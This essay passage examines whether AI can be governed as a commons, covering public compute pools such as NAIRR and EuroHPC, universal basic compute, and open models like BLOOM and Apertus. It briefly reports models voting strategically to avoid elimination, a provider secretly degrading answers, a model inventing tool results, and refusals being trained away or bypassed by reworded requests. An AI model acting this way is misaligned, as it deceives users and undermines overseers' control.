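If owning data gives so little control over models, communities might try to own the other resources AI needs as well. Verdegem (2022) proposed an early version of this in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, with common ownership of data, compute and expertise. Data trusts would hold the data, governments would pool money for public computers, and better-funded universities could keep researchers who now leave for large companies. Verdegem preferred this to breaking up the companies, because much of a social network's value comes from connecting everyone. Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy has no separate layer for expertise, though expertise is as scarce as compute, since a researcher who joins a company is no longer available to a university.

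Kostakis and Tympas go further and argue that communities can already build useful AI for themselves. They blame the enormous size of today's models on the pursuit of profit and hold that small, specialised models can match large ones. They also value being able to inspect a system. In an experiment they describe, the YouTuber PewDiePie had several AI models vote on one another's answers and told them he would eliminate any that kept failing to win votes. The models began to vote strategically to avoid elimination. PewDiePie could see and fix this because he controlled the whole system, whereas a company's customers could not have. Kostakis and Tympas want AI to rest on open source, public funding, democratic control and social ownership.

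Te Hiku supports part of this case. It shows that a community can train a good model for one task in one language, though such a model is much narrower than a frontier model that can do many kinds of work. Te Hiku has also kept control by restricting who may use its work and for what, which fits badly with the demand for openness. Kostakis and Tympas describe an AI commons as openly accessible, and Verdegem defines the commons as resources that all members of society can use. Both descriptions are close to open access.

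Alex Chalmers attacks proposals of this kind in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. The essay is aimed at campaign groups such as the AI Now Institute, but most of its objections also apply to Kostakis and Tympas. It is often unclear which community should govern an AI system that people use all over the world. Meetings tend to attract activists and professionals rather than a fair sample of the people the system affects. Somebody also has to pay for the compute, set technical standards and settle disputes between communities, and Chalmers thinks voluntary agreement cannot do this. Changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the work requires a central plant, an argument Chalmers traces to Marx's quarrel with the anarchist Proudhon.

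Chalmers also argues that a world of small models would lack public benefits like AlphaFold. But AlphaFold is a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so the example is a stronger argument against small budgets than against narrow models.

Chalmers's essay draws on Ostrom's idea that local bodies work well when a higher tier gives them basic rules and a place to settle disputes. In Valencia, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal that has met weekly for at least five centuries resolves conflicts between them. For AI, Chalmers would have governments handle the few dangers that need central rules, such as the theft of frontier models' weights, and leave most other questions to bodies with relevant knowledge. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge more to doctors who ignore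 professional norms. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities, so they would gain less by capturing any one regulator.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Kostakis and Tympas also want governments to provide money and legal recognition, and they write that nobody has ever built a commons at a single scale. They disagree with Chalmers mainly over whether communities should build AI or only govern how people use it. Governing use is more practical for frontier models, but it can leave out the people those models affect most. Chalmers reads Ostrom as showing that a commons works when the people who bear the consequences govern it, but would have oncologists govern AI in cancer care, where patients bear the gravest consequences. Professional bodies also have their own interests. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that taxi drivers, if asked as experts, might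 call driverless cars unsafe to protect their jobs.

Of the five rights, a licensing board gains some management and exclusion rights over the use of AI in its field, but none over the model itself. Chalmers concedes that frontier production would remain concentrated however many such bodies existed. A handful of companies would still own most of the compute and decide which models to train.

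## Public computing power and equal shares of it

A government that wants to reduce companies' control over computing power can buy machines, or time on other people's machines, and let researchers and small firms use them. The United States and the European Union already do this, and California has passed a law to prepare for it. A rival proposal would give every person an equal share of computing power without requiring them to apply.

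### The American and Californian pools

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, gives researchers and educators in the United States access to computers, data and trained models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the pilot as a federation of government supercomputers, industry cloud credits, datasets and models, coordinated by a small NSF team. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a public cloud in California, puts the pilot's capacity at about 5,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that is now a common unit of compute.

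In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR with a partner in Texas. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money pays for staff, training and a national portal, but not for research or new machines. NAIRR therefore still relies on computers that others provide. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, including large technology companies, and a company that lends cloud credits can stop doing so.

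Applicants request computing time from NAIRR, which now allocates it monthly, according to Granted. NSF and other federal agencies set the goals and requirements for the operations centre. The centre plans a user forum and other feedback channels that will let researchers comment on the rules, but the agencies will still make those rules.

CalCompute, the Californian pool, has no machines, no budget and no way to apply for access. SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, calls for a consortium to design it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The text of the statute on Counsel Stack describes a fully owned cloud platform, inside the University of California if possible, with staff to run it and train its users. The consortium would have 14 unpaid members, report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve. But it cannot form until the Legislature provides money, the UC CalCompute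 Coalition explains, and by May 2026 the Legislature had provided none. A nonprofit using the name CalCompute, which is not a government agency, is asking for donations to write a framework report.

### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

Europe's pool is much larger. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a joint body of the EU and participating countries, has deployed 12 supercomputers. It also oversees 19 "AI factories", which offer free support to start-ups and small firms. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 at €7 billion. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 H100s.

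Any European organisation that does open research, including companies, may apply for time on the supercomputers. According to *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC JU manages between 35% and 50% of the time on its machines and provides it free of charge. Scientific and technical experts review most large requests. The criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan, according to *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) by IT4I, a Czech computing centre. The largest grants last a year and provide up to 3 million node hours (a node is one of the many linked computers in a machine). Applicants for these wait about six months after the cut-off date. A faster scheme for AI research gives six months of time to projects that pass review, on a first-come, first-served basis, but EuroHPC JU warns that high demand may leave some machines unavailable.

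The planned "gigafactories" work differently. EuroHPC is looking for up to seven consortia to build very large AI data centres, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion each. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), four medium-sized sites must start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100 chips and grow to 75,000, and three large ones must go from 40,000 to 100,000. The EU will pay for computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match that. Each consortium raises the rest of the money, owns its site and sells most of the computing time to other customers.

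Public bodies would be important customers with some extra powers. A Public Governance Body must approve any substantial change of ownership, as well as foreign access agreements that raise security concerns. Of the five rights, it has a veto over alienation and a small part of exclusion. It has less control over management. If a government needs the machines for one very large training run, the consortium only has to make room "on a best-efforts basis". Global cloud companies may also rent part of a site and run it themselves, free of many of the rules meant to keep the site under European control. The rules on screening users still apply to them.

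The plan has so far struggled to attract bidders. EuroHPC moved the original deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It later gave medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC's notice of 5 November kept the 3 December deadline for large projects, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* later reported an extension to 30 December to give bidders more time.

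Several groups intend to bid. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* mentions consortia around Telefónica, Orange and Telia, but reports that Deutsche Telekom has doubts about the economics. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays an account from the outlet Reporter, in which participants in the process said that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. Free compute time for researchers is in high demand while paid time for companies may not be, which suggests that many who want public compute can't pay for it.

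### What each pool could train

The table roughly compares these pools with a frontier company's machines. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Each total in the table is this figure multiplied by the number of chips. The company is xAI, now part of SpaceX. In January 2026, xAI said its Colossus data centres in Memphis had the capacity of over a million H100s.

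| Pool or cluster | H100 equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | 5,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Large gigafactory, complete | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| xAI's Colossus sites | 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The whole NAIRR pilot has enough computing power to do roughly that much in 100 days if it did nothing else, but its chips are spread over too many separate machines to train such a model in practice. SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In 100 days, JUPITER would fall just short of that threshold and a complete gigafactory would easily pass it. xAI could do ten times as much as the gigafactory in the same period.

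Together, the seven gigafactories would have the capacity of at least 600,000 H100s, well under what xAI had at the start of 2026. Their first phase may not open until the second half of 2028, and the expansion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed on. Public machines do not give the public a frontier model of its own, but they can produce useful models, such as Apertus, which Swiss institutions trained on a public supercomputer. They also let academics test and adapt models that others have built.

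### Who makes EuroHPC's rules

EuroHPC is the most developed of the three pools, so it is the best one to judge against Ostrom's design principles. It does well on boundaries, since it is clear which countries belong and who may apply. It is also nested, because national centres run the machines and EuroHPC allocates only its own share of the computing time. Contributions roughly match benefits, because the EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and manages up to half the time on them.

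Monitoring is regular, but the monitors do not answer to the users. The 2021 founding law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires each computing centre to send the Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of access time every January. Penalties and dispute resolution look weaker. Users promise to credit EuroHPC in their publications and to report on their results, but the general conditions list these duties without any scale of penalties. The law gives the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over disputes about agreements with the computing centres. This is unlike the quick, inexpensive forum that Ostrom found among irrigators, and it does not help a scientist with a complaint about a rejected proposal.

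The largest gap is in collective choice. The European Commission and each participating state appoint one representative to the Governing Board, which decides on strategy, funding and the conditions of access. A committee of independent experts ranks proposals, and the Governing Board approves the largest grants, most recently in a decision EuroHPC JU published in November 2026. Users have two ways to be heard. Some sit on an advisory board whose members the Governing Board appoints. Ten volunteers also form a User Forum Coordination Group, which gives regular feedback but, according to EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* page, is not part of the governance structure.

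PRACE, an association of users and computing centres, objected to this arrangement while EuroHPC was setting it up. PRACE's *Establishing an independent user forum for the European HPC ecosystem* (2024) argues that an organisation that runs its own user forum can hardly expect frank criticism from it. PRACE wanted independent bodies to collect feedback under their own rules, and EuroHPC to record it and draw up a plan in response. PRACE had an interest in this, since it had handled applications for EuroHPC until the end of 2022 and offered to be one of these bodies. Even under its proposal, EuroHPC could still decline to act on the feedback.

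A scientist who wants to use JUPITER therefore has a right to apply and, if the application succeeds, rights of access and withdrawal for a limited time. The governments hold the rights of management and exclusion. EuroHPC could fairly be called a commons of states, because the states pay for it and make its rules together, but its users are in much the same position as holders of salmon permits in Alaska. EuroHPC's users are better off than a company's customers in one respect, since they know the criteria in advance and experts outside the board judge their proposals.

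### An equal share for everyone

In May 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested on the *All-In* podcast that the future might bring "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would receive a slice of the compute behind a future model, which they could use, resell or donate, for instance to cancer research. Nobody would have to write a proposal or persuade a committee to get a share, which gives the idea an advantage for equal standing over any research pool.

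Each person's share would depend on the provider's capacity, the fraction set aside, and the population. Suppose a provider has the capacity of a million H100s and must set aside a tenth of it for a population of 100 million. Those 100,000 chips run for 8,760 hours a year, which makes 876 million chip-hours, or 8.76 for each person. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, each person's share is worth about $17.50 a year. A person could put many questions to a model with it but could not train a serious model. About eight million people would have to pool a year's shares to reach SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations.

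Suppose people can sell their shares, and a buyer offers $15 for a year's share when 70 million people would get only $5 worth of use out of theirs. Each gains $10 by selling, and the buyer gets 70,000 chips, almost a medium-sized gigafactory, for about $1.05 billion. In 100 days it could train a model well above the SB 53 threshold, while the other 30 million people still hold 8.76 hours each. If the buyer is the provider itself, it now controls 97% of its capacity, and the public's share has fallen from 10% to 3%.

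This can happen even if the sellers are sensible and well informed. They are in a similar position to the herders on Hardin's pasture, who add an animal whenever their own gain, *b*, is greater than their share of the total harm, *c*/*n*. Here *b* is the $10 gain from selling and *n* is 100 million people, so a self-interested person would refuse to sell only if selling that one share did more than $1 billion of harm to the population as a whole. No single share could do that much harm, so people sell even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Permanent sales would make matters worse, because someone who sold during one hard month would have nothing to sell or withhold the next year.

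A ban on sale would prevent this, but in the example it would cost the 70 million would-be sellers $10 each, or $700 million in total, a year. People who are short of money and have little use for compute would feel the loss most. If they left their shares unused, chips would stand idle unless the provider could reassign the time. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because people could run jobs for others and charge for the results. To catch this, the provider would have to inspect what people do with their shares, which would give it a new power over them. A ban that also covered gifts would stop patients from pooling their computing time for medical research.

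Milder rules could avoid much of this drawback. People might be allowed to lease their shares for a year at a time but not sell them, and the law could bar the provider from leasing them back. If no buyer could lease more than 1% of the public share, it would take at least 70 buyers to lease those 70,000 chips, as long as someone checked that the buyers did not secretly have the same owner. People could also lend their computing time to a cooperative in which every lender has a vote. This would give them some management rights as well as withdrawal rights, and it comes closest to a commons. Those who only want the money might do better with a cash dividend, which needs no market in chips.

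Even with a perfect ban, the provider would still decide which models people can run and what they may use them for. The legal definition of a share also matters. If the law guarantees a fixed number of chip-hours and the provider doubles its capacity every year, the public's share falls from 10% to 1.25% in three years. A share defined as a percentage would grow with capacity, but somebody independent would have to measure the total capacity.

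### A research commons and a plan for data

Equal shares spread compute too thinly for research. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants to concentrate it instead in an institution that no single company controls. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he called for a "research commons" that would give leading scientists frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would all contribute.

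The essay's example is a policy of the AI company Anthropic that allowed it to secretly worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. Pettit's account of domination supports this objection, because the researchers were subject to a power that the company could use without telling them, and the company kept that power after the reversal.

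Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. That is a good reason to let more researchers study frontier models, but it doesn't settle which researchers should have access. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A research commons would need rules on membership and penalties, and Konwinski proposes none. The essay's example to follow is the early internet, which was closer to open access than to a commons because anyone could build on it without permission.

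The small press isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence*, dated November 2026, proposes a "separation of powers for computation", under which those who hold data would be separate from those who compute with it. New forms of cryptography would let a program use information without its holder handing it over. People would grant "computational warrants", each allowing one agreed use of their data, instead of the general access they grant today. Rebuilt public universities would anchor the system, and the plan also includes open chip designs and cooperative infrastructure.

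The plan dismisses proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and by Altman to give the public shares in AI companies, on the ground that people would earn a little from the taking of their own knowledge. The plan itself has limited reach, because it governs what goes into models and on what terms, but not the models or their output. The Māori speech recordings in Whisper showed that a say over data gives people little control over a finished model, especially when the developer can find other data. Warrants would give people real bargaining power only if developers could no longer take what they need from the open web.

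### Cost, obsolescence and state control

Money is the most obvious obstacle to all these schemes. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. The hope is that scarcity will push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. That may well happen, but it would improve research without giving the public a frontier model. The gigafactories come nearest to the required scale, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of the €5 billion it may spend on them.

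A public pool of computing power also needs continual spending, because chips fall behind within a few years, unlike the grass on a well-kept pasture, which grows back. EuroHPC's founding law allows the board to sell or scrap its largest machines five years after they pass their acceptance test. If a public pool started at a tenth of a company's capacity and stayed the same size while the company's capacity doubled each year, it would have about 0.3% of the company's capacity after five years. The gigafactory tender is meant to guard against this by requiring up-to-date chips and ruling out a higher price for the same performance in the second phase. It cannot guarantee the next budget, so the users of a public pool depend on politicians to renew its funding every few years.

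That dependence is part of a wider worry about state control, since the government that pays for a pool can choose its purposes. Bruch notes that NAIRR's operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme for scientific discovery with AI, and a later administration could redirect the centre or close it. Officials who ration compute could also favour loyal institutions over those that criticise the government. The danger is modest while public pools are small and researchers have other sources of compute, but it would grow if a state came to own most of a country's compute.

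Several pools of public computing power under different authorities would be safer than one. If EuroHPC turns a scientist down, they can try a national centre, and a CalCompute inside the University of California would not depend on the federal budget. Users would be safer still if they had seats on the bodies that allocate computing time, with a vote on the criteria and a right of appeal. Neither NAIRR nor EuroHPC offers this, though it would cost very little compared with the chips.

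## Models built and released as shared resources

A finished model is easier to share than the machines used to train it, because people who download the published weights can run them on their own computers without applying for computing time. Researchers have trained several large language models on public supercomputers to share them this way, including BLOOM, which an international group called BigScience released in 2022, and Apertus, which Swiss institutions released in 2025.

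### From BLOOM to Apertus

The company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers. Two French public bodies, CNRS and GENCI, gave it computing time worth about €3 million on a state supercomputer near Paris. The workshop's model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Le Scao et al., *BLOOM*, 2022). It was trained on 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Participants formed working groups to choose the data, the design and the licence, so the builders ran the project much as members run a commons. The workshop ended in 2022. Some participants soon released a version that followed instructions better, but the group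 never trained a second BLOOM.

Apertus has permanent institutions behind it. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, through the Swiss AI Initiative. The initiative began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) from CSCS and 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities' governing organisation. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. An earlier edition (2025) estimates that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million GPU-hours. The number of operations is 17 times BLOOM's total and a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A million H100s working at 40% of their peak, as assumed earlier for xAI's Colossus sites, could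 repeat the run in under five hours.

The Swiss team used only openly available text and took unusual care over consent. Website owners can tell automated crawlers to keep out by posting a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text. The team instead checked the files as they stood in January 2025 and deleted text from sites that blocked crawlers by then, even text collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. But the team treated the lack of a file as consent, so this is still the kind of opt-out rule that Lilly Brown of Magabala Books opposes.

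The latest release is Apertus 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the team trained the existing large model on 2 trillion more tokens and the small one on 4 trillion more. The new versions can interpret images and audio and take in four times as much text at once. Apertus 2.0 is in training and due in 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*.

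The builders decide what changes. The initiative has a steering committee, and EPFL's *Apertus* assigns updates to a development team from the three institutions. Outsiders can help, but they have no vote on what the team trains next. A month before the release of version 1.5, 15 organisations tested it, and one found a faulty setting that let the larger model invent the results of tools it was using. Users of an assistant run by the Swiss company Proton can donate their conversations for research.

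### How good Apertus is, and who uses it

Xu and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download. Apertus and OLMo are "fully open", meaning that their developers publish the training data and methods as well as the weights. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen come with open weights only. The scores in the table are percentages, measured with the models' optional step-by-step reasoning switched off.

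| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |

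Version 1.5 is a clear improvement, and the smaller model followed instructions better than every other model of similar size in the comparison. But the 70B model scores below Gemma and Qwen on all five tests, even though each of those models has less than half as many parameters. The science questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

None of these rivals is a frontier model, so Apertus is even further behind the frontier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives no score for the first 70B Apertus on its Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at release, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Imanol Schlag, one of the project's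 leaders, says the project does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models.

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Swissinfo also reports at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 derived versions. The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents. The model suits the canton's migration office because its files are sensitive and in many languages. A newsroom in Basel uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts, and Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not used it for clients because too many of its answers went beyond their sources.

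### Why open weights are not yet a commons

The full title of the BLOOM paper calls it an "open-access" model, which is also the correct term in the vocabulary of the commons. Anyone may copy published weights without belonging to a group or owing anything in return. The developer alone decides whether to make another model, what to train it on and whether to publish it.

Copying a model's weights doesn't wear them out, so the difficulty is paying for the next version. Suppose 1,000 firms use a free model, each would gain 50,000 from a better one, and training it would cost 20 million. Together the firms would gain 50 million, so the new model is worth building. But each firm could use the new model whether or not it had helped pay for it, and no firm would spend 20 million to gain 50,000.

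If *n* users would each gain *b* from a new version that costs *c*, no single user will build it when *c* is between *b* and *nb*, even though the group would profit. Hardin's herders faced the same conflict between individual and group interest over the same range, but they took too much, whereas the users of a free model contribute too little. Many of the groups Ostrom studied could deny water or fish to people who did no maintenance, but nobody can deny published weights to a firm that did not help pay for them.

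Somebody with a separate motive therefore has to pay, and that funder also tends to make the decisions. The Swiss government pays partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and a company may pay to win customers for its other services.

Open weights still give users protection against domination by a supplier that subscribers to a closed service lack. If ETH Zurich closed the project, Ticino could keep running its copy. It could also retrain the copy if it disagreed with any of the principles behind the model's behaviour, which the Apertus team publishes in a charter. Of the five rights, everybody has access and withdrawal, and each user has the right to manage their own copy. The protection weakens as the copy falls behind newer models and the user comes to need the developer's next release.

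American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they perform well, cost little and are easy to adapt. The chairs see a security risk and warn that companies would need years to replace the models. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American open models. The trend reduces the control held by the few American companies at the frontier, but firms that build on Qwen have no more say over its next version than they have over the next GPT.

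"Openwashing" means advertising an AI system as open while holding back much of what people would need to study, rebuild or replace it. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that companies use the language of openness to avoid regulation and to benefit from unpaid work by outside developers. They also argue that even a thoroughly open system leaves a few large companies in control of compute, data and the routes to customers.

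Item-by-item audits are one defence against openwashing. The OSAI Index checks a model's licence, documentation and other parts separately, so a model is not rated fully open just because its weights are published. Apertus is not an example of openwashing, because its data and methods are published. But Widder and colleagues' second point also applies to Apertus, because very few of the people who may legally repeat its training have the 6 million GPU-hours required.

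### Licences that add duties

A licence can attach conditions to a model that anyone may download. BLOOM's licence forbids specific uses, including giving medical advice, and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits. Apertus is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use and modification. People who download it from the project's Hugging Face page must also accept an acceptable-use policy, but Apache 2.0 lets them pass the files to others, who may never see that policy.

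Em Lenartowicz, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, would put the duties elsewhere. Lenartowicz, in *The AI Commons Licence*, argues that the important rules lie in the contracts under which organisations buy, sell and run AI systems. The proposed AI Commons Licence Suite is a set of standard clauses for such contracts, and the parties can adopt one kind or several:

- Value clauses share the money that automation saves, for instance with the staff it affects.
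- Transparency clauses require test results, records of changes and reports of incidents.
- Sustainability clauses require comparable figures for energy and emissions.
- Access clauses reserve capacity for public-interest users or limit prices.
- Reciprocity clauses return part of the income to the shared resources a product draws on.
- Governance clauses give named people the right to review, pause or change a system.

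One of Lenartowicz's examples is a camera system in a housing association, where the association and the vendor would normally choose the settings. Under a governance clause, they could not switch on facial recognition or share footage with the police without a decision by a residents' board. After a serious incident, the board could demand an outside review and have particular features temporarily switched off, which is the kind of moderate penalty that AI institutions mostly lack. The residents would gain management rights over a system they don't own. Some clauses would also bind any company that resold the system, and a buyer could demand matching commitments from its own suppliers.

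Such duties are harder to enforce on released weights than on a running service. Open-source licences can pass duties on because copying a program without permission infringes copyright. It is doubtful that copyright covers weights, because a computer calculates them and no human writes them. A contract binds only those who sign it, so a person who gets the weights from a third party may owe the developer nothing. Even where a licence is valid, the developer rarely learns what people do with copies on their own machines. Lenartowicz's clauses are easier to enforce because they govern a running service between known parties, who can withhold payment or go to court. But the residents may not be parties to the contract, so it must give them enforceable rights of their own.

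The larger obstacle is getting companies to sign. A small firm that needs a frontier model has to accept the provider's terms, whereas a housing association can choose another camera vendor. Large buyers, especially governments, could insist on the clauses, as Lenartowicz suggests for platforms dealing with vendors. When the article appeared, Lenartowicz was still looking for live projects to test the clauses on. CLEA's *AI Commons Commitments (AICC), a licence framework for AI deployments* records that the framework moved in November 2026 to an organisation called AI Commons, which continues it as "Deployment Commitments".

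### The public AI movement

Campaigners for "public AI" want publicly accountable AI to become part of the infrastructure. In an August 2026 interview with Mother Jones, B Cavello, director of emerging technologies at the Aspen Institute, said the movement calls for public access, accountability for what developers build as well as for harm, and lasting public goods. Cavello compares the goal to electricity, with a utility that must serve everyone alongside private generators and batteries. Cavello demands that every data centre set aside 20% of its capacity for public purposes, and thinks spreading the ability to build AI matters more than taking a share of the large companies' revenue.

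The interview's main example is AIPotluck, an initiative of Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and other organisations. The initiative brings together open-source developers who have each built one part of an AI system, so that they can offer a complete one. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that its chatbot, Alpha Chat, took seven weeks to build and runs on Apertus. EPFL neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data. Another organisation, called Public AI, runs Apertus 1.5 for users around the world, some of whom don't need to log in, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

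These projects make a public model useful to people who cannot run one themselves, but they also add organisations that make decisions. A user of Alpha Chat depends on Current AI for the service and on the Swiss team for the model, and has no vote in either. The user is still better off than with a closed model, because another group can start a rival service with the same weights.

### Will smaller models catch up?

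Public models would need far less money if the advantage of spending more wore off. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will. They start from a scaling law, an observed relation between the compute *C* used in training and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 / *C*^0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part above 1.7 by about 30%. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by about 3.57 each year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Putting their values into the formula gives the following gaps.

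| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. People who only want to run a model should catch up sooner, because the model size they can afford grows about ninefold a year. The evidence available in 2025 supported the prediction about running models better than the one about training them. Models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens were closing in on the best ones on a test of general knowledge. The sparse data on cheaply trained models suggested that their gap with the best ones was steady or growing.

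In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, well ahead of Muse Ember, a low-cost model from Meta, which scored 36. Many of the tests in this index are long programming or office tasks, where small differences in accuracy compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, compared with only 5% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect in their own model, where the leader stayed ahead for longer on tasks with more steps. They also doubt that their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. Frontier developers now rely heavily on both methods.

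Defenders of the argument can answer that 2026 is too early to judge it, and that a large gap on the hardest tasks may not matter to most users. Ticino's translators don't need a model that can run a research project, and the scores of Gemma and Qwen show how much a fairly small model can do. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to make, and Google and Alibaba are already powerful companies. Small models are also often trained on the output of larger ones, so their progress can depend on the companies they are supposed to catch. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect useful AI to become widely available, but much less reason to expect control over the most capable systems to spread, particularly where rivals compete and a slight lead is enough to win.

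### Releases that nobody can undo

If an open-weight model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its publisher can only release a better version and ask people to use it, whereas a company can switch off a closed model. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* advises users to download new weights every six months, partly because the team handles requests to delete personal data by changing its filters for later versions. The team can warn people about a problem using the email addresses collected on the download page, but it cannot make them delete their copies.

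Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability. In their tests, the released 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that people had worded to get round its training. Before release, the team also gave outside evaluators access to versions with the refusals removed, to find out how much the model could help someone trying to build a weapon, for example. A single likely and serious danger would have been enough to stop the release.

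That is a sensible way to test an open model, and for Apertus the risk is probably small, since stronger models are already available to download. But this defence weakens as the project's models become more capable. A public model that reached the frontier would also have the dangerous abilities of other frontier models, and testers can miss abilities that someone later finds a way to bring out.

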